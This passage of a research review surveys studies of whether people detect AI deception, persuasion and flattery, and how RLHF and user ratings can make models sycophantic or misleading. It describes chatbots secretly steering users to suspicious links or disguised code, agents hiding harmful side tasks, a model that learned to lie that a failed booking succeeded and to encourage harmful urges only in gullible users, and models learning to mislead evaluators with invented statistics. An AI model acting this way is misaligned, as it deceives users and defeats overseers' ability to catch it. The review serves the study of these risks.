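Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities provide more natural conversations, in which people talked to a chatbot without being told it might deceive them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave new readers transcripts from two of these tests.

In Web of Lies, participants answered a factual question and said how confident they were. They then talked to an assistant that was either honest or instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and answered the question again. In Hidden Agenda, participants believed they were talking to a helpful tutor, but the tutor had a secret goal, such as getting them to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address or run disguised code in their browser.

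Xu and colleagues paid online workers with experience evaluating AI models to read transcripts and answer yes or no to the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" The table shows their accuracy on 60 transcripts from each test, along with the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The final column shows the score a judge would get on all 100 transcripts in a set by always answering "yes".

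| Test | Individual readers | Majority of readers | GPT-5-mini | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 67% |
| Hidden Agenda | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 64% |

These scores are far above the usual 54% accuracy at detecting human lies, but most of the transcripts were deceptive, so a reader could have beaten 60% by calling every one deceptive. In Web of Lies, individual readers were only about six points better than a judge who did this. The samples were also small, and in Hidden Agenda the majority of readers beat GPT-5-mini by a single transcript.

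In Hidden Agenda, human readers were better than GPT-5-mini at noticing social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards somebody's email address. The model was better at spotting technical threats, such as a suspicious link presented as a learning resource.

Web of Lies also allowed readers to detect dishonesty by checking facts. They could search the internet or consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The dishonest assistant always defended a wrong answer, so a reader who looked up the answer could flag the assistant without forming any view of what it believed. Part of the readers' score may therefore reflect their ability to judge accuracy.

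Xu and colleagues used a third set of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents carried out office tasks while secretly pursuing a harmful side task. Individual readers were right only 43.8% of the time, even though 67% of the full set was deceptive. The scoring may have been unfair to them, because Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent had completed the side task and non-deceptive otherwise. A reader who noticed an agent trying and failing to steal data would have been marked wrong for calling it suspicious.

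### The selection problem

Most readers of the deceptive conversations in Web of Lies and Hidden Agenda recognized that something was wrong. This doesn't show that readers detect deception better than participants do, since Xu and colleagues chose those conversations because the participants had been swayed. For Web of Lies, they chose conversations with a dishonest assistant in which the participant gave up a correct answer or lost more than 20% of their confidence in it. For Hidden Agenda, they chose conversations in which the participant did what the tutor secretly wanted by clicking the link, running the code or supplying the address.

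An invented example shows how much this selection can distort a comparison. Suppose 100 people each talk to a deceptive chatbot, and 60 of them detect the deception. Suppose readers also have a 60% chance of detecting it in any of the conversations, whatever the participant concluded. If researchers keep only the 40 conversations in which the participant was fooled, the participants score 0% and the readers score 60%. If they keep only the 60 in which the participant detected the deception, the participants score 100% and the readers still score 60%. The two groups are equally able, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the choice of transcripts.

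Readers and participants probably find some of the same conversations difficult, so readers would do worse on the 40 that fooled the participants than on the rest. The participants would still score zero on those 40, and the readers would still seem to have an advantage. The only way to avoid this is to include conversations regardless of whether they fooled the participants.

The non-deceptive transcripts in Hidden Agenda are a further problem. Xu and colleagues took the opening turns of a real conversation, before any deception, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the rest, including the user's side. This kept them similar in length and structure to the deceptive transcripts. But in the deceptive transcripts, a real person was led to a link, some code or an email address, and the constructed ones may have contained nothing like that. Readers could have done well by looking for such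 requests, or by noticing that the user didn't sound like a person. Web of Lies is a fairer test in this respect because its non-deceptive transcripts were real conversations with an honest assistant.

Readers also had a question to answer that the participants didn't, and in truth-default theory that question is a trigger for doubt. Xu and colleagues accidentally showed how much it matters to keep asking it. In one version of their study, GPT-5-mini divided each transcript into smaller tasks, some of which people could help with, and then combined the answers into a verdict. It turned one conversation containing a malicious link into ten questions about gardening (weeds, groundcover and how to deter cats) and none about the tutor's behaviour. That version got all 17 deception-test items in its final evaluation wrong.

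Finally, the participants' behaviour doesn't show how honest they thought the chatbot was. Someone can click a link while wondering about the tutor's motives, or keep a correct answer while thinking the assistant made an honest mistake. Xu and colleagues don't report the participants' judgments of the chatbot's honesty, so the transcript readers' judgments can't be compared with them.

### The missing experiment

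No published study appears to have asked both interlocutors and transcript readers to judge a language model's honesty in the same conversations. Two recent experiments on manipulation collected judgments only from interlocutors. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to an assistant and could flag any message that seemed manipulative. Ten of the 28 assistant messages that each person saw were scripted manipulations, so the researchers knew which ones people should have flagged. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an assistant with a hidden incentive and then described in their own words what they thought it was trying to achieve. Both studies compared different groups of interlocutors, with and without some form of help.

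Researchers could add readers to any of these designs. The *RogueAI* games may be the easiest place to start, because each saved game has a known deceptive suspect and a player's verdict. New readers could read all 415 games, including those the player got right, and judge which suspect was deceptive. Using every game would avoid selecting by outcome, and the readers would see the same questions and answers as the players.

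Such a study could detect a large difference between the roles, like the 16-point gap in the first displaced Turing test. It would probably be too small to detect a gap of one or two points, like the one in Bond and DePaulo's averages. Even with many readers for each game, the players' own score would be uncertain by about five points either way.

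## What users notice when a model persuades or flatters them

The *RogueAI* players knew that one of their two suspects was deceptive, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually have no such warning. In several large experiments, researchers have had models argue with participants, sell to them or flatter them, so the participants were both interlocutors and targets.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people changed their minds, whether they trusted the model, and whether they noticed any dishonesty. If true claims and good arguments changed someone's mind, there was no dishonesty to notice. People can also suspect a model of lying and still take its advice, or miss a lie that has no effect on them.

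### Persuasion with true and false claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

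Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

This difference could come from the content each group saw rather than from taking part in a conversation. The people who read the message were also targets of persuasion, and the message probably made fewer claims than a nine-minute conversation.

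The number of claims a model makes seems to strongly affect how persuasive it is. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and rated 81% accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

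The models probably persuaded people through the quantity of information, which became less reliable as they produced more of it, rather than through the false claims themselves. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was also no more persuasive when told to make information up than when told to use facts, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

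*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments in which 6,923 people talked with AI models or with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Afterwards, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). People's feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

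This is good evidence that people did not notice false claims, but weaker evidence that they would miss deliberate lies, because the researchers did not know what the persuaders believed. Someone who correctly recognized a false claim as an honest mistake would have had no reason to report a lie.

People also had little chance to check what they were told. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

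### Models that argue for wrong answers

Quizzes can measure how often a model leads people to a wrong answer. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with rewards for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random. The quiz takers knew their partner's input might not be helpful.

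| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so they were wrong almost 30% of the time without any influence from Claude. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time. Claude's arguments lowered accuracy by 15 points, or about one in five of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. These errors don't show that anyone thought Claude was honest, because a quiz taker with no idea of the answer might suspect a trick and still prefer Claude's argument to a guess.

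The quiz takers did become warier. The share who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed it to a right answer did not fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that people relied on Claude less after it had argued against a right answer in which they stayed at least 80% confident. They followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an episode and 60.5% afterwards, with no comparable drop for human persuaders. However, to recognize that Claude was misleading them, they already had to be confident of the right answer.

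Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people cannot rely on their own knowledge. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a model. Students in a preliminary study got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the model still had.

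When Jones and colleagues revealed the right answer after each conversation, people learned quickly. A model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, respectively. The researchers conclude that without feedback, a model's record made no difference to how persuasive it was.

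So talking with a model that was wrong every time did not, by itself, make people rely on it less. They needed evidence from outside the conversation, as people usually do to discover a lie in everyday life. Jones and colleagues describe these percentages as measures of trust, but they measure whether people adopted the model's answer.

### Noticing a sales pitch

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices and their awareness of persuasion separately. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick a book to keep from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked with a shopping assistant run by one of five recent models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which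 books the system had favoured.

The detection score in the table is the percentage of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
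| Assistant argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant argued for them and concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Warnings and labels nearly doubled the detection score but did not significantly change what people chose. Participants who saw a label and still picked a sponsored book may have heard an honest case for a book they liked. Concealment halved the detection score but also made the assistant less persuasive, presumably because the assistant had to tone down its pitch. The number of people a model persuades is therefore a poor measure of how many it deceives.

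Most participants scored zero because they noticed nothing. When the assistant argued for sponsored books without labeling them, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. About 10% reported bias with the neutral assistant, judging from the published scores. If those reports count as false alarms, participants' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5, or about 0.25 when the assistant concealed its intent. These figures are rough because the neutral assistant also gave sponsored books the best positions. But a judge with a d′ of 0.5 and no leaning toward either answer would have reported bias about 60% of the time when the assistant argued for sponsored books, so much of the participants' failure to notice probably came from a high threshold for reporting bias rather than from a lack of clues.

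Learning which books were sponsored changed few decisions. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points among people whose assistant had argued for sponsored books. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, too, the researchers measured whether people went along with the manipulation separately from whether they flagged it.

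### Trust in a model that flatters

Sycophancy should be harder to notice than persuasion, because a model that agrees with people gives them little reason to doubt it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

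People rated the flattering model's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. The integrity scale includes items on whether the model is truthful and genuine, so it comes close to a rating of honesty. Talking with the flattering model also led people to rate themselves 25% more "in the right" in the conflict than people who had talked with the critical model, and made them 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

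Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that people described the critical model this way about as often. Neither description was correct, because both models had instructions about which side to take. Those instructions also mean that nobody can score the trust ratings as right or wrong. Either model may have been insincere, and the experiment did not establish how GPT-4o itself judged anyone's conflict.

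The experiment also had no neutral model, so it cannot show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to separating these effects. In that study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The model was either left in its ordinary form, with no special instructions, or told to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, or to put accuracy first and disagree when it had good reason. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version about 0.5 lower than the ordinary one for trust and 0.8 lower for respect. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

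This suggests that a model loses more trust by disagreeing than it gains by flattering users more. But the ordinary model was already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of benchmark questions, so there may have been little trust left to gain. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and people may have disliked that rather than the disagreement.

In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press the model to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Yet people trusted the strongly sycophantic version about as much as the ordinary one. Their conversations were about matters of opinion, so they had little chance to discover its weakness.

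Differences in trust were also not matched by differences in influence. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. In another of Cheng's experiments, the researchers told some people that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but sycophancy had just as much effect on their view of the conflict.

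### Noticing flattery

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices solved problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. The researchers did not tell participants whether to expect a difference, and most noticed none. One participant who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Another said they had been too absorbed in the task to notice. Both explanations fit theories discussed earlier, because nothing had triggered the participants' doubts and the work took up their attention.

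People notice sycophancy much better when a researcher asks them about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. The researchers had built the chatbots to differ, so ordinary models would be harder to tell apart. People can also recognize that a chatbot agrees too readily without judging it dishonest.

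Some users test for sycophancy themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who asked about things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing, and compared the replies with books, search results or other models. Some pretended to be a different person. This can expose sycophancy because a model that judges writing on its merits should give the same verdict whoever is asking.

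Naveed and Fain's results suggest that such a test could be powerful. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini's feedback was more positive than its feedback without the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. When the user said they really disliked the work, the feedback was more positive in 2.2% of comparisons. Someone who reads only one of these conversations sees praise or criticism that the work may well deserve. The user can start a second conversation and compare the answers, but a transcript reader can compare them only if someone else has started one.

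People who notice flattery don't always discount it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites studies in which some users became more sceptical once they noticed flattery, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One user described the chatbot as manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". The paper also models a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This knowledge made the user less likely to spiral into a false belief but did not remove the risk.

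### Readers in the user's place

These experiments show that users often miss false claims and steering, and that they can trust a model that merely agrees with them, but they do not show that taking part in the conversation is the reason. The people who missed the false political claims were also the targets of the persuasion and had only minutes to consider dozens of claims. Isolating the effect of taking part would require a yoked design, in which other people read the same conversations under the same time limit.

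Two of Cheng's experiments come closest to such a comparison. In these, 1,605 people read about a conflict someone else had posted online, along with a single reply that either sided with the poster or told the poster they were wrong. The table shows how many points higher people rated the flattering replies, on scales of about seven points.

| Rating | Users discussing their own conflict | Readers of somebody else's conflict (two experiments) |
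|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 0.46 | 0.64 and 0.90 |
| Trust in competence | 0.43 | 0.47 and 0.68 |
| Trust in integrity | 0.45 | 0.61 and 0.68 |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.61 | 0.83 and 0.96 |

The effects on readers were at least as large as those on users. If flattery won trust mainly by making people feel better about their own behaviour, the users should have shown larger effects. But the researchers had asked the readers to imagine that the conflict was their own, so they were not ordinary observers. The readers also judged different conflicts from the users, and saw a single prepared reply instead of having eight rounds of conversation. A reviewer with no stake in the dispute might notice the flattery immediately when reading a log, or might find the model as fair as its user did.

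## User ratings and paid raters as training signals

Developers train models on ratings from users, who judge conversations they have taken part in, and from paid raters, who mostly judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. Developers usually ask which answer is better, or simply whether the user liked it, so dishonesty lowers a rating only if the rater notices it and minds. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up misjudges one conversation, but training the next model on millions of such ratings can affect everyone who uses it.

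### From a rating to a change in the model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer builds a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. In the most common version, the scores have to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible under the rule

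chance that raters prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops it from moving too far from where it began. In the idealized case,

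new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β is the optimization pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

Users usually react to one response at a time instead of comparing two. A developer can train a reward model to predict these reactions, or train directly on the conversations that users liked and disliked.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is right, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Training raises the score, but it makes answers more accurate only to the extent that the people whose judgments determine the score could tell which answers were accurate.

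### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, all answers that endorse the belief get one score and all answers that correct it get another. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βg),

where g is the score of the agreeing answers minus the score of the correcting ones. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, g is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table uses invented numbers to show how often a model would agree with false beliefs after training, if it did so 30% of the time before.

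| Optimization pressure (β) | Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Raters prefer correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

One group of raters picks the wrong answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, so they are almost equally unreliable, yet they produce opposite models. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a shared bias does not, and stronger optimization pushes the model further in the direction of that bias. The bias may have little to do with the answers themselves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shifts in the raters' own state can bias their choices, and optimization could amplify this bias in the same way.

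The result also depends on how often the model agreed with false beliefs to begin with. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% at a β of 10, so a model that is sure of its facts is harder to corrupt. Real answers also vary in score within each group, which complicates the rule. Raters might mildly prefer agreement in most comparisons but reject a few agreeing answers so firmly that the average score still favours correction. Under heavy optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can instead push the model towards agreement.

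Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added remarks in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

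They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen ones more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimizing for these scores would therefore have corrected more false beliefs on most prompts but confirmed more of them on a large minority.

### Training on users' reactions

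User feedback is attractive to developers because it is free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from it. They had other language models play the users, and trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on the conversations these simulated users rated especially well or badly.

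In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is a clearer case of dishonesty than most, because the error message was in the model's context. Anyone with the tool's log could have caught the lie immediately.

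In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as the urge to take drugs. The researchers set up only 2% of the users to reward encouragement to act on them, and gave those users background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not reveal that the users were gullible.

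Encouraging everybody would have lost the model good ratings from the 98% of users who weren't susceptible, so it could earn the most reward by telling the two groups apart. Behaviour like this is hard to catch by sampling, because an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

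Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to read transcripts and remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter removed only the dishonesty that GPT-4o-mini recognized, so the model could still learn from the dishonesty that GPT-4o-mini missed.

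The study's weak point is that its users rewarded bad behaviour because of instructions the researchers wrote. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them.

Meta has since trained on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and combined its score with existing scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. A small weight on the heart score raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

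Both versions scored somewhat lower on safety, and the version with the larger weight lost more on helpfulness. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation, so goodbyes correlate with hearts whether or not the answer was good. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to refusals. Han and colleagues did not measure honesty, but unwelcome truths seem likely to get similarly low scores.

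### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The ratings may not have been the only cause, since the update also included changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI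 described its explanation as an early assessment.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their impression. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

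The testers and users had both talked with the model, so taking part in the conversation can't explain why they disagreed. The testers were assessing the model's behaviour and knew OpenAI's written standards for it well. The users wanted help or company, and their ratings probably reflected what they liked accurately. OpenAI mistakenly treated these ratings as evidence that the model was behaving well.

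User ratings were also part of both the training and the test of its results, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them.

### Ratings, distorted beliefs and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared users' ratings with a third-party reading of the same conversations. The third party, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for what the paper calls disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their own values. It graded each of these on a four-level scale from none to severe.

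Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common severe type was the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076%. In some of these conversations, Claude told users they were right to believe that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets. These cases arose mostly because Claude sycophantically agreed with what users already believed, and much less often because it made something up.

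For the comparison with ratings, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

When the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings depended on its type. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief because of Claude still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted on its guidance against their own values gave ratings well below average. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition.

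This difference makes sense if users rate a conversation by what they know at the time. A user whose message caused an argument has learned something from outside the conversation, while a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy may have learned nothing that would count against Claude.

Part of the difference comes from the method, though. Claude identified regretted actions partly from users' expressions of regret, and people who complain to a chatbot are likely to rate it badly. The method also misses users who regretted a message later and never returned to say so.

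The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and they don't show whether those users would have preferred a more candid reply. Over 95% of the AI grader's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The grades also don't measure honesty, since a model that confirms a delusion could be insincere or simply wrong. But the higher ratings appeared consistently across subject areas, so they don't just reflect a preference for conversations about relationships or health.

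A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies hardly changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The model's scores neither clearly favoured disempowering replies, as the thumbs-up data suggest users do, nor counteracted that preference.

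### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Paid raters are less likely than users to be judging praise of their own work or advice about their own quarrels. Their main problem is that they have only a few minutes to decide whether an answer is right. In their 2024 experiments, Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students with programming experience, to judge the models' work from before and after training.

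The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages; reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
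| Passages; reward model based on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the passages, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the first reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the second. The readers had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with the first reward model they did worse than chance. A greater readiness to approve can't explain the rise in errors. Only about half the answers were right, so approving more answers indiscriminately would have added about as many correct verdicts as wrong ones.

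After training, the model supported wrong answers with authoritative-sounding invented statistics and argued for them consistently, whereas the original model had sometimes contradicted itself. Its programs became more tangled, so the programmers relied more on their own tests, which tended to be as simple as those used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a programmer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its layout made the mistake easy to find. The programmers don't seem to have been careless, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

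The evaluators judged correctness rather than honesty. A tangled program that happens to pass simple tests is not necessarily dishonest, though an invented statistic may well be.

### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the passage experiments. Carroll also co-led the work on simulated users. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and almost all it could learn was to sound convincing.

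Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they used a newer language model that could take in the whole passage, and they also gave the passage to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the training with the other reward model.

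They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply included in that version, Wen's team explains that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long document. They also say that truncating text is common in training and that many companies can't afford to avoid it.

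The reply is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the language model, because a developer would have little reason to train a model on questions about text it can't see. The false approvals in the table show that people can become much worse at judging a model after it has trained on a poor signal. But the results on the passages are not good evidence that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has an effect this large. The repeat experiment suggests that much depends on whether the judge has the evidence, because a judge who can't see the passage can reward only plausibility, not accuracy.

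Misleading answers can also survive fact-checking if every statement in them is true. Misleading people this way is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025) compared models before and after RLHF, and reports that evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating after training, an increase of 48%. On one set of tests, the trained model also paltered more and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims.

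### How the two kinds of rating go wrong

Users err by rewarding answers that please them, and outside raters err by rewarding answers that look right in the time they have. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings should produce more sycophancy than training on outside raters' ratings. A person who writes a prompt containing a mistake probably believes it and will tend to prefer an answer that agrees, whereas an outside rater may know better. But an outside rater may also prefer the kinder answer. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

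A model also has more information about its judge when the judge is the user. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user's own messages, however, may reveal what that user wants to hear. Paid raters are open to the same targeting when they chat with the model themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's early training data, because their messages may reveal the same thing.

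Users and paid raters can both be misled when they cannot see the relevant evidence. A paid rater who read the booking conversations without the tool's log would have had no more reason than the simulated users to doubt that the booking had gone through.

None of these studies trained copies of the same model on the two kinds of rating and compared how honest they became. The passage experiments come closest, though they weren't designed for this comparison. One of Wen's reward models learned from people who judged arguments as outsiders, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points with each. But neither reward model saw the passages, so both could reward only plausibility, and the similar results are little evidence about which group gives the better training signal.

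## Experiments with debating models and AI judges

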